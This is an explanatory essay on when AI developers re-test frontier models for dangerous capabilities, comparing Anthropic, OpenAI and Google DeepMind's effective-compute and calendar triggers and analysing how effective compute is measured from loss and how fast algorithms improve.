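# When to Re-Test AI Models: Effective Compute, Calendar Intervals and Automated AI Research

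## The rules that tied re-testing to effective compute and to the calendar

A re-testing trigger is a condition that requires an AI developer to test a model again for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published one in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's required new tests after a set increase in effective compute or a set number of months, whichever came first. Effective compute is the amount of computation, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), that a fixed baseline training method would need to match a model's performance. It doubles when a developer doubles the computation it spends on training, or finds a method that needs half as much computation for the same result. All three companies have since withdrawn these fixed intervals, and OpenAI remarked in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it now improves models more often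 and sometimes without major new training runs.

The triggers come from frontier safety frameworks, which set out how a developer tests its strongest models for severe risks and what it will do if the results are bad. According to *Scaling AI Safely*, a review from the Federation of American Scientists, the evaluation group ARC Evals (now METR) helped Anthropic write its framework, which came out in September 2023. OpenAI published a similarly structured one that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had done so by December 2025.

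### How developers build a model and test it

A developer makes a language model in stages. In pretraining, it feeds a neural network a large body of text and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the network predicts the next fragment of text well. Post-training covers all later changes to the weights, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Engineers then add scaffolding, which is software that supplies tools, memory, planning loops or extra copies of the model. Each time someone uses the model, it uses inference compute, the computation needed for answering rather than training.

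A model's ability can rise at any of these stages. METR notes that fine-tuning, better prompts, scaffolding, and tools for running code or searching the web can all improve a model substantially after pretraining. A model that could not do something dangerous in March may therefore be able to do it in June with the same weights and better software around them.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's policy, defined it in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) as a test of whether a model could do a task "if it were trying to". He distinguished this from testing whether the model would ever try, which he thought nobody yet knew how to do reliably.

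For a sense of what such a test involves, Anthropic (2023) printed five sample tasks in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In one, the model must set up a working imitation of Anthropic's own service that steals customers' access keys. In another it must write a program that spreads copies of an AI agent across unprotected machines on a test network. A human expert would need roughly two to eight hours for each task. The model gets ten tries, and a single success counts as a pass, because a developer can probably turn a 10 percent success rate into a much higher one without great effort. The alarm goes off when the model passes half the tasks. (Passing, in this field, is the bad outcome.)

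The test measures a model against a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) is the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", and one of them is a model that could triple the pace of algorithmic progress at a leading laboratory.

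### Why a full test is an occasional event

Testing continuously would be simplest, and the cost of computation is not the main obstacle. Anthropic budgeted about $1,000 per attempt, roughly the cost of a human expert for a day. Ten attempts at each of five tasks would therefore cost at most $50,000, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

Testing is slow because it takes preparation and human labour. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may fail a test by refusing, so testers need a version without that training. They also need to fine-tune it for the kind of task being tested and give it good tools. This work is called elicitation, and without it the test will understate what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model. Someone then has to read the transcripts and work out whether each failure reflects a limit of the model or a poor set-up. A model halfway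 through training is even harder to test, because it has not yet been through the later stages and its performance may not rise in line with the computation used so far. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic hoped to finish a full round of testing, including the final decision, within about a month.

Testing only before release is too late for some risks, though it would be cheaper. A model with dangerous abilities is a hazard as soon as its weights exist, because somebody may steal them. A developer therefore wants to detect those abilities before the model overshoots a threshold during training. If a model had already overshot one, Anthropic's 2023 plan was for staff to lock down the weights immediately, and for the chief executive and the head of information security to consider deleting them.

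Anthropic therefore set out a two-step process in 2024. A preliminary check that takes few resources establishes whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. The definition of "notably" matters a great deal because it determines when full re-testing is required. A model below that threshold gets no full test unless the company's responsible scaling officer orders one.

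### The clauses

OpenAI's version appeared in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Side by side, the four original clauses read as follows.

| Date | Developer | Growth in effective compute | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training" | "every 3 months to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements" |
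| December 2023 | OpenAI | "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough" | none |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | "every 6x in effective compute" (an aim) | "every 3 months of fine-tuning progress" (an aim) |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | "4x or more in Effective Compute" | "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both defined effective compute to include algorithmic progress. Anthropic also stated in 2023 that by "scaling" it meant raising capabilities through more compute or through algorithmic improvements. The common complaint that these rules track computation and ignore better algorithms is therefore wrong on the companies' own definitions, although the measurement may not capture all of that progress in practice.

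It is hard to tell what "or major algorithmic breakthrough" adds to OpenAI's clause, because the document never defines effective compute. If the measure already counts algorithmic progress, a major breakthrough should push it past 2x anyway, and the phrase is a backstop for gains that the measurement misses. If OpenAI meant something closer to raw training compute, the phrase is the main way for algorithmic progress to trigger a re-test. OpenAI was certainly thinking about such progress, since a statement two months earlier (OpenAI, 2023) explained that it had avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because capability can jump without much growth in scale, for example through better algorithms.

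In one of the framework's practice scenarios, the safety team discovers a much more effective way of prompting and forecasts that cybersecurity risk will reach the top level within six months. The technique uses no training compute, so a count of training compute would not register it. OpenAI presented the 2x step as one example within a broader promise to test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change". It set no interval in months for the tests, though the safety team had to report to management every month. The public summary, as quoted in Zvi's review from the same month, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, made a narrower promise to test at every 2x increase in effective compute during training runs, without mentioning breakthroughs.

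The calendar triggers exist to account for fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding, which come in the later stages of a model's development. Anthropic said in its 2024 policy that it used calendar time as a proxy because it did not yet have a metric that could estimate the effect of these techniques more precisely. By then the company had also doubled the interval from three months to six, having found that three months left teams too little time for thorough work.

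Google DeepMind's phrase "3 months of fine-tuning progress" could mean three calendar months, or as much progress as three months usually bring. The two readings are equivalent as long as research moves at a steady pace. If research speeds up, only the second would bring the next test forward. Anthropic's "six months' worth" is similarly ambiguous, but the next sentence of the policy makes clear that it means calendar time.

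Naver, a South Korean internet company, also adopted a rule like those of the three. According to METR, it aimed to test every quarter, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold. Naver wrote "performance" where the others had written "effective compute", and justified using computation as an indicator by noting that AI systems usually get better as they get bigger.

### The safety buffer

A model might cross a capability threshold between tests, so developers designed tests to warn them before a model reached it. Google DeepMind called its tests "early warning evaluations" and said in a footnote that it would design tests it was confident a model would pass before coming within 6x in effective compute, or 3 months of fine-tuning, of the critical level. The safety buffer is the margin between the point where a model passes the warning test and the threshold itself.

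Suppose that a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. (Nobody knows this number in advance, which is a large part of the difficulty.) With a buffer of 6x, a model should pass the warning test by 100 units. In the worst case, a model is tested at 99 units and just fails to trigger the warning. Under a rule of testing every 6x, the next test is due at 594 units, so the scheme works in theory, but with a margin of only 6 units. If the developer keeps training during the test, the model may reach 600 units before the results are in. A warning test that models pass well before 100 units would leave more room, and the footnote allows for one, but Google DeepMind committed to no figure beyond the 6x.

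Anthropic had seen this problem in 2023 and made the buffer larger than the testing interval. It tested at every 4x increase in effective compute and aimed for a buffer of 6x, so that training could continue during the tests. In the same worst case, the next test comes at 396 units, and effective compute can grow by another factor of 1.5 before it reaches 600.

All of this depends on a test that trips at one sixth of the dangerous level and not at one half, and it is far from clear that anyone could build one. Anthropic set a low pass mark, the 50 percent of tasks described above, but published no calculation linking that mark to a factor of six. A year later it dropped the 6x figure, conceding that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". It instead asked staff for informal forecasts of how much a model would improve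 before the next round of testing. If a model came out just under a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could also allow less than the usual 4x growth before the next test.

The buffer also depends on abilities arriving gradually, as Hubinger acknowledged in the discussion under *RSPs are pauses done right*. He wanted developers to keep testing while the next generation was in training, and thought this would get them "pretty far" as long as there was some continuity in capabilities. He considered a very abrupt jump unlikely, but granted that dangerous abilities tend to rise together, which gives more warning signs but also means they could all arrive at once. Zvi was more worried about OpenAI's version of the approach, and thought its biggest danger was failing to anticipate trouble exactly when something discontinuous happens.

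A test can also miss capabilities that later techniques bring out. Hubinger regarded capability evaluation as mostly solved in theory, given proper effort. A commenter on the same post replied that for misuse this holds only if the testers' elicitation methods are as good as anything people will develop later. The commenter seems right, since Anthropic wrote that nobody can currently put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. Its 2023 definition of a dangerous model partly allowed for this by including any model that could reach the dangerous level with post-training costing less than 1 percent of the original training. That covers techniques known on the day of the test. For later ones, either the buffer has to be large enough to cover the added capability, or the calendar trigger has to prompt a re-test.

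### Where the multiples came from

None of the three developers explained its chosen number. Anthropic gave a reason for making the buffer larger than the interval and added that it might test every 2x at higher levels of risk, but it did not say why the interval should start at 4x. Google DeepMind said that a 6x increase in effective compute corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the usual practice of enlarging the model and its training data by the same factor, since the square root of six is about 2.45. The comparison indicates the size of the step but does not show that the step is safe. OpenAI gave no reason for 2x.

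The rules differ widely in how often they require tests. Google DeepMind's 6x step is a little over two and a half doublings, so over the same stretch of progress OpenAI's rule would require two or three tests for each one under Google DeepMind's. The companies may have weighed the labour of testing against the risk of overshooting and reached different conclusions, but none of them published that reasoning.

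In October 2023, a commenter under Hubinger's post asked why Anthropic had chosen 4x, and worried that such a step "could hide a lot" at very large scales. A model in training with three times the compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, would not have triggered a re-test by its size alone, and the commenter wanted to know what such a model could do. Nobody answered there, though the policy suggests an answer. A 3x model is well inside a 6x buffer, so it should be safe to leave until the next test. That argument became much weaker in 2024, when Anthropic dropped the 6x figure and kept the 4x interval.

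Critics of Google DeepMind's framework had a simpler objection, that the company had promised nothing. The text supports this objection. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "aiming to evaluate" its models at the stated intervals, described the framework as exploratory, and hoped to have it in operation by early 2025.

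## What effective compute measures and how it is calculated

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both tied their tests to effective compute, the compute that a fixed baseline method would need to match a model's performance. Their definitions differ in how developers calculate it and which improvements it covers.

### Where the idea came from

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, worked out the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). To measure progress in algorithms separately from growth in hardware, they held performance constant. They counted the operations that later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that set off much of the modern interest in neural networks. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet.

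They then multiplied this efficiency gain by the growth in training compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the raw training compute of the largest experiments grew 300,000-fold, and by 2018 the best image classifier needed 25 times less compute than AlexNet. The product, 7.5 million, is their estimate of the growth in effective compute. It rests on a thought experiment in which someone scales up a 2012 model until it matches a 2018 one, using more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but dropped the idea because nobody could observe the result.

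Nobody can observe the scaled-up 2012 model, but earlier work offered a way to estimate its performance. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) tested translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition, and found that error falls along a power law as training scales up. This means each tenfold increase in scale cuts the remaining error by the same proportion. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found a similar law for language models and training compute. Hernandez and Brown suggested that extending such a curve could show how far an old method would have to grow to match a new one, without running the experiment. Google DeepMind and Anthropic took up this suggestion in their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's definition of effective compute links to the 2017 paper, and Anthropic calls it a "scaling-trend-based metric".

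### Three definitions

In its simplest form, effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes it. If a new method needs half as much compute as the old one to reach the same performance, and the developer also uses three times as much compute on the run, effective compute grows 6x. The calculation is harder when the efficiency gain isn't a single known number, which is often the case because some techniques help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique worth 1.1x in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4x in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

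Anthropic's policy of May 2025 (version 2.2) defines effective compute by performance instead. Effective compute has grown by a factor of K if a pretrained model performs as well on the relevant tasks as the baseline model would have with K times its training compute. To use this definition, a developer needs a measure of performance and a curve that shows how the baseline improves with compute. The developer can calculate the increase without knowing which techniques produced it or how much each one contributed.

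The policy does not specify the baseline. It could be the method used for the last fully tested model, in which case the developer needs a new curve after every round of testing but never has to extend it far. It could also be one fixed, older method, which keeps the unit constant over the years but requires longer and longer extrapolation.

Google DeepMind described effective compute as a measure of a model's performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. Model size and dataset size matter separately from compute because the same compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more, and a poor balance between the two yields a worse model. Google DeepMind published no formula, so it is unclear whether the company meant to measure a finished model's performance or to predict it from the plan for the training run.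 A prediction would let the developer schedule the test before training started, but it would not reflect anything unexpected that happened during training.

The three versions agree if a new method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale and everyone counts the same kinds of improvement. Anthropic counted different kinds within a single document. In the appendix to its 2025 policy, it multiplies yearly growth of 4.2x in raw compute, 2.8x in algorithmic efficiency and 3x from post-training, which is an informal estimate, to get roughly 35x a year. This is the product version with post-training included. The company used it to define its highest threshold for AI research, which is effective compute growing about 1,000x in one year, or about as much as it would normally grow in two. The re-testing clause in the same policy counts only the pretrained model in effective compute and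 covers fine-tuning by re-testing at calendar intervals. By the company's estimate, the ratio between the two measures triples every year.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a different inconsistency. It defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. This definition counted fine-tuning, but the policy suggested tracking effective compute by the model's loss on a test set, which barely reflects most of what fine-tuning is meant to improve.

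### From a loss to a multiple

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Some researchers report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

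To turn a loss into effective compute, a developer sets aside some text that none of the models has trained on. It trains a series of models by the baseline method, from very small up to the largest it can afford, and records the loss of each on that text. Then it fits a curve:

L = E + A × C^(−a)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because even a perfect model could not predict every word. The remainder, L − E, is the reducible loss. The exponent a determines how quickly the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows, and A sets its overall size.

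The developer then measures the new model's loss on the same text and reads the curve backwards, from loss to compute:

C = (A / (L − E))^(1/a)

For a re-testing trigger only the growth matters, and A cancels:

K = (old reducible loss / new reducible loss)^(1/a)

Suppose that the last fully tested model followed the baseline method, used 10^24 FLOP and has a loss of 2.00, and that the floor is 1.00. Anthropic's policy gives no curve, so these numbers and the exponents below are invented. The new model has a loss of 1.90, so reducible loss has fallen 10 percent, from 1.00 to 0.90. With an exponent of 0.05, K is 1/0.9 raised to the twentieth power, so effective compute has grown about 8.2x and a full test is due under a 4x rule. If the new run used twice the raw compute, the remaining factor of 4.1 came from better methods.

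Because of the twentieth power, a small change in loss corresponds to a large multiple of effective compute. A 4x step lowers the reducible loss by only 6.7 percent. In the example, the loss falls from 2.00 to about 1.93 between one full test and the next. OpenAI's 2x step would lower the reducible loss by 3.4 percent, and Google DeepMind's 6x step would lower it by 8.6 percent.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that GPT-4 had perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, or roughly 10x to 30x as much. Under a 4x rule, an increase of that size would have required one or two full tests.

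### How small errors move a model across the trigger

The same calculation also magnifies errors. The table shows how much growth in effective compute a developer would report for a given cut in reducible loss, under three values of the exponent.

| Cut in reducible loss | a = 0.04 | a = 0.05 | a = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6x | 2.8x | 2.4x |
| 7% | 6.1x | 4.3x | 3.4x |
| 10% | 13.9x | 8.2x | 5.8x |

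If the scaling exponent is 0.05, a 7 percent cut in loss is enough to trigger a test under a 4x rule. If the true exponent is 0.06, the same cut means effective compute has grown only 3.4x and no test is due. If it is 0.04, effective compute has already grown 6.1x and the test is late.

Errors in the measured loss have a similar effect. With an exponent of 0.05, a loss of 1.93 means effective compute has grown 4.3x since the last test, while a loss of 1.94 means it has grown 3.4x. An error of half a percent in the loss can therefore change whether the model is re-tested.

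Real measurements have been off by more than that. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the learning-rate schedule, which controls how strongly training adjusts a model's weights, the measured efficiency of their models often rose by 2x to 4x, with no meaningful difference in final performance. They also noted that AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If training had stopped there, the headline efficiency gain would have been 30x instead of 44x. These figures are for image classifiers trained to a target accuracy, and a language model's loss on a large body of text is probably a steadier measure. Still, seemingly minor training choices can shift the result by as much as the increase that is meant to trigger re-testing.

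The floor is another source of error, which can be large for outsiders working from published losses. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed loss as a common measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. According to a summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the post gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. With an exponent of 0.05, effective compute grew 5.4x if the floor is zero and 35x if it is 0.5, and both floors are guesses. Pachocki listed the unknown floor among the problems with the measure, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026).

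An error in the floor matters less for a developer that has trained the baseline series. If the developer sets the floor too high, the fitted exponent comes out larger, and over a single step the two errors nearly cancel. In the invented example, moving the floor from 1.00 to 0.90 or 1.10, and adjusting the exponent to keep the curve's slope the same, changes the measured growth from 4.27x to 4.25x or 4.30x. So a wrong floor should not by itself make a 4x rule unreliable, as long as the baseline curve starts close to the models being compared.

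Measurement error also matters less when progress is fast. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI base models on one set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until the trend changed in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. An error of 0.01 in the loss was therefore equivalent to more than five months of progress before the change, and to about three weeks after it. A developer would still misjudge the size of a step by as much as before, but it would discover the mistake sooner.

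Anthropic also used effective compute for a second purpose, where precision mattered more. If a model needed the stronger security standard and the company could not yet meet it, Anthropic promised not to train any model of "comparable or greater" capability, which it defined as "1x or more in Effective Compute". It would monitor the next model during pretraining and pause if its effective compute reached that of the existing model. In the invented example, an error of 0.01 in the loss shifts the estimate by about 20 percent either way, so a company that meant to pause at 1x could pause at 0.8x or 1.2x without knowing it. The policy provided no margin around this threshold, although 20 percent is small compared with the other uncertainties.

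### Does the unit ignore algorithms?

Under the performance-matching definition, effective compute accounts for better algorithms, contrary to the charge that it ignores them, because it is calculated from a model's loss regardless of how that loss was achieved. A better optimiser, architecture or training schedule lowers the loss, which raises K, and a high enough K triggers a test. A developer could therefore trigger tests repeatedly while keeping its raw training compute flat for years. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who preferred loss to a plain count of computation because much of the recent acceleration seems to be in compute efficiency.

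A narrower version of the complaint is still valid, because effective compute counts only what improves the chosen measure of performance. A poor measure will miss real gains, and the two obvious measures, loss and test scores, can disagree.

*What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests that better training data may improve a model's performance on tasks much more than it lowers the loss. For example, if a developer replaces half its web text with worked science problems, the model may become far better at science while predicting ordinary web pages no better than before, or slightly worse. The improvement might then show up on a science exam but not in the model's loss on web text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using the recipes and datasets of different years. Loss on one fixed dataset could not compare models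 that had learned from different data, so they used a set of mostly multiple-choice benchmarks and accepted noisier results. They found that data had contributed more than model design, so failing to capture the effect of better data is a serious weakness in a trigger based on loss.

Post-training is the other large omission from effective compute measured by pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability scale. A trigger based on loss would have treated o3 as having 1x the effective compute of GPT-4o, so o3 would have received a full test only if a calendar interval had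 elapsed or somebody had decided it needed one.

Test scores reflect these gains, and a developer can convert them into effective compute in the same way. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The relation between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's other models shows how much compute it would have taken to reach that score without the newer methods. However, scores cannot rise above 100 percent, and a developer can train a model towards a particular test.

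### What Anthropic admitted

Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 policy that the metric was unfinished. In a footnote, it said it planned to track effective compute during pretraining on a weighted combination of datasets, such as coding and science, that were relevant to its thresholds. It called this "an open research question" and said it would explore other methods. It also described the concept as "fairly new" and reserved the right to replace it with something similar. In another footnote, it said it was still researching how to include fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding in one overall metric.

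The policy also doesn't specify whether to use loss or test scores. The main text describes a model that does better on "automated tests in risk-relevant domains", which seems to mean scores, while the footnote's plan to follow datasets during pretraining seems closer to loss. Tracking during pretraining lets a developer notice a 4x step while there is still time to stop. But a half-trained model is hard to test for the abilities that the thresholds describe, and loss, the earliest measure available, is also the least direct measure of those abilities. Kaplan points out that loss does help with forecasting, because it can indicate how strong a model will be after pretraining.

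A company that may choose the datasets, the weights and the baseline has considerable control over the result. Larsen and colleagues give an absurd example of how loss can mislead. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur, yet it could be extremely capable. Their less obvious cases are more worrying, because a company might change how it splits text into fragments, or train for an objective other than predicting the next fragment, and nobody could easily tell whether that was research or gaming. They conclude that a limit based on loss needs either good faith or competent auditors who read the training code and data. A trigger for re-testing has the same weakness, since a model that looks worse than it is gets tested later. Anthropic planned an outside review about once a year, but it would check whether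 the company had followed its procedures, not the substance.

### Where the calculation gives odd answers

A weighted average can hide a gain in one field. Suppose a developer gives coding and biology equal weight, with the same floor and exponent for both, and a new model's reducible loss falls by 10 percent on code and not at all on biology. Effective compute has grown 8.2x on code alone, but the average reducible loss has fallen by only 5 percent, which corresponds to 2.8x growth, so the model gets no full test. If code had 70 percent of the weight, the growth would be 4.3x and the model would be tested. The policy does not give the weights. Using the largest gain in any one field would be more likely to catch dangerous abilities, but would require more tests.

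Uneven progress of this kind is common. Hernandez and Brown found a 44x gain for image classification and a 61x gain for machine translation in about half the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for a speed-up in four measures of ability and found none in one of them, a coding test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools. This may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. OpenAI measured its published losses on its own code, so they might not show a gain in biology at all.

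Effective compute is harder to use as a trigger for re-testing when abilities jump suddenly. Suppose that models trained by the baseline method score 2 percent on some dangerous task with 1 unit of compute, 3 percent with 10 units and 60 percent with 20. A developer last tested a model at 10 units, and its new model scores 60 percent. Under the performance-matching definition, effective compute has grown 2x, which is correct because the baseline would have made the same leap with twice the compute. The model has gone from useless to fairly competent, but the growth is still well short of a 4x trigger. Effective compute measures how far a model has moved along the baseline's curve, and much of the increase in danger may occur over a short stretch of that curve. Where the curve is flat, effective compute is hard to estimate, because scores of 2 and 3 percent are too close to reliably distinguish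 1 unit from 10.

Loss falls smoothly, so it avoids the flat stretches and the jumps, but it also gives no sign of which abilities are about to appear. OpenAI's models had already fallen below a loss of 0.8 when, as overfeed.news reports, one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The loss curve has no distinctive feature at 0.76. Loss and broader measures also don't always move together. In 2026, OpenAI's losses broke from their earlier trend, while two capability indices, which combine many benchmarks into one score, did not. A trigger tied to loss would therefore have led to more frequent tests that year, while one tied to either index would not. To explain the gap, METR has suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*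 (2026), a Swedish news report.

The calculation is least reliable when the new model lies far beyond anything the baseline method has produced. Nobody will spend a frontier training budget on a 2020 method just to check the curve, so the curve has to be extrapolated. Epoch AI describes one study of algorithmic progress that ran experiments at up to 10^18 FLOP and drew conclusions about 10^23, an extrapolation of five orders of magnitude. At that distance, the errors in the floor and the exponent no longer cancel. If the new model in the invented example had a loss of 1.50 instead of 1.93, the three floors that agreed on about 4.3x would give growth of 0.6 million, 1 million and 2.2 million times. The lowest and highest estimates differ by nearly a full 4x step.

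If the new model's loss falls below the fitted floor, the formula has no answer, because no amount of compute would have brought the baseline there. Hernandez and Brown anticipated a similar problem. Scaling up an early game-playing system to the level of AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more, and in other cases the comparison would yield "an astronomical number that might not have much meaning". They recommended looking at the whole curve instead. A re-testing rule needs a single number, so the practical remedy is to fit a new baseline every generation and compare only neighbouring generations. Companies probably already do this for their own research, since Davidson thinks they likely measure algorithmic progress every few months.

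## How fast algorithms improve, and why one multiplier does not fit all scales

A developer that calculates effective compute by multiplying raw compute by the gain in efficiency needs an estimate of that gain. Researchers have published central estimates of both 3x and 10x a year, and the choice between them can change whether a test is due. Suppose a company must re-test when effective compute has grown 4x, and it begins a training run four months after its last one with twice the raw compute. If its methods become 3x more efficient each year, effective compute has grown 2.9x and no test is required, but at 10x a year it has grown 4.3x and the test is due.

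### Estimates from public models

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with comparable losses on standard test texts, such as Wikipedia articles. Then they fitted a scaling law that takes account of the date:

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff is the number of weights in the model and D_eff is the amount of training text, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication. The two fractions are the errors due to a finite model and finite data, and α and β determine how fast those errors shrink as N_eff and D_eff grow. Training compute is roughly proportional to weights times data, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of effective compute.

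By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of about 2.7x a year. The 95 percent interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3x to 1.8x a year. The study excludes post-training. It found that growth in compute contributed more to the overall improvement than algorithms did.

The formula wrongly gives every developer the same efficiency in the same year. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how, in September 2026, a small company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about one-fiftieth of the operations. Such differences can bias estimates of algorithmic progress, as Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) explains, because a company decides how much data and compute to use after it has seen how good its methods are. If the companies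 with the best methods also train on the most data, the fit attributes part of the methods' effect to the data and understates algorithmic progress. If good methods instead lead companies to use less data, the fit overstates progress. In a simulation with true progress of 45 percent a year, the estimate was 16.5 percent in the first case and 93 percent in the second.

There is some evidence for the second case. Controlled experiments put the exponent for data at about 0.37, while the fit by Ho and colleagues gave about 0.04. Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that the study overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, which would lengthen the halving time to more than six years. The mismatch could have other causes, and Ho and colleagues attributed it to the scale of the models in their data. However, Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, has since written for Epoch AI that the objection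 is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a capability index instead of loss. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) drew a line through the models that reached a given level of ability with the least training compute at each date. The table includes Epoch AI's best guess and the wider ranges it has compiled.

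| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | about 3x | 1.5x to 64x, after a data update |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI | Models from 2023 to 2025, with post-training | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x |
| Epoch AI | A judgement from all the evidence, with post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x |

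Some sources still give lower figures. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x a year, which matches the original 2024 interval rather than the wider one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly 3x to 4x, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The highest estimates rest on few models, and a line fitted to a few points can have almost any slope. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI shows how fragile the method is by pointing out that, at this pace, training compute efficiency would improve about 240 million times in a year.

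MIRI's figure also measures catch-up, or how much less compute it takes over time to match a level that somebody has already reached. Part of that reduction comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's outputs without counting the compute used to train the large one. Distillation doesn't help a company get beyond the best existing model, which is where re-testing matters most. The rate for a frontier developer therefore seems more likely to be near the lower estimates, though the evidence is too poor to rule out 10x.

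### Two curves with different slopes

All of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, which would shift the whole curve sideways on a chart of loss against compute. A new method may instead make the curve steeper. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their formula in which the exponents could change over time, and these predicted the losses of models left out of the fit almost as well as the main version. They could not tell from their data which kind of progress had occurred.

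A steeper curve changes the arithmetic. If an old method has a reducible loss of A_old × C^(−a_old) and a new one of A_new × C^(−a_new), the old method matches the new one when it uses this many times as much compute:

K = (A_old / A_new)^(1/a_old) × C^(a_new/a_old − 1)

C is the compute of the new model. If the two exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and K is the same at every scale. If the new exponent is larger, K grows with C, so no single number describes how much better the new method is.

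Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured such a pair. The older method is the LSTM, a network that reads text one fragment after another and was standard before 2017. The newer one is the transformer, which compares all the fragments in a passage with each other and underlies today's language models. For an early transformer they found an exponent of 0.089, against 0.067 for the LSTM. With their rounded fits and a floor of 1.9, the curves look like this:

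| Training compute (FLOP) | LSTM loss | Transformer loss | Compute the LSTM needs to match the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 5.26 | 4.72 | 14x |
| 10^18 | 4.37 | 3.77 | 62x |
| 10^20 | 3.71 | 3.14 | 280x |
| 10^22 | 3.23 | 2.73 | 1,300x |

Only the first row is safely within the range of the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million weights. Someone who compared the two designs at that scale and applied the result to a 10^22 FLOP run would understate the gain by a factor of about 90.

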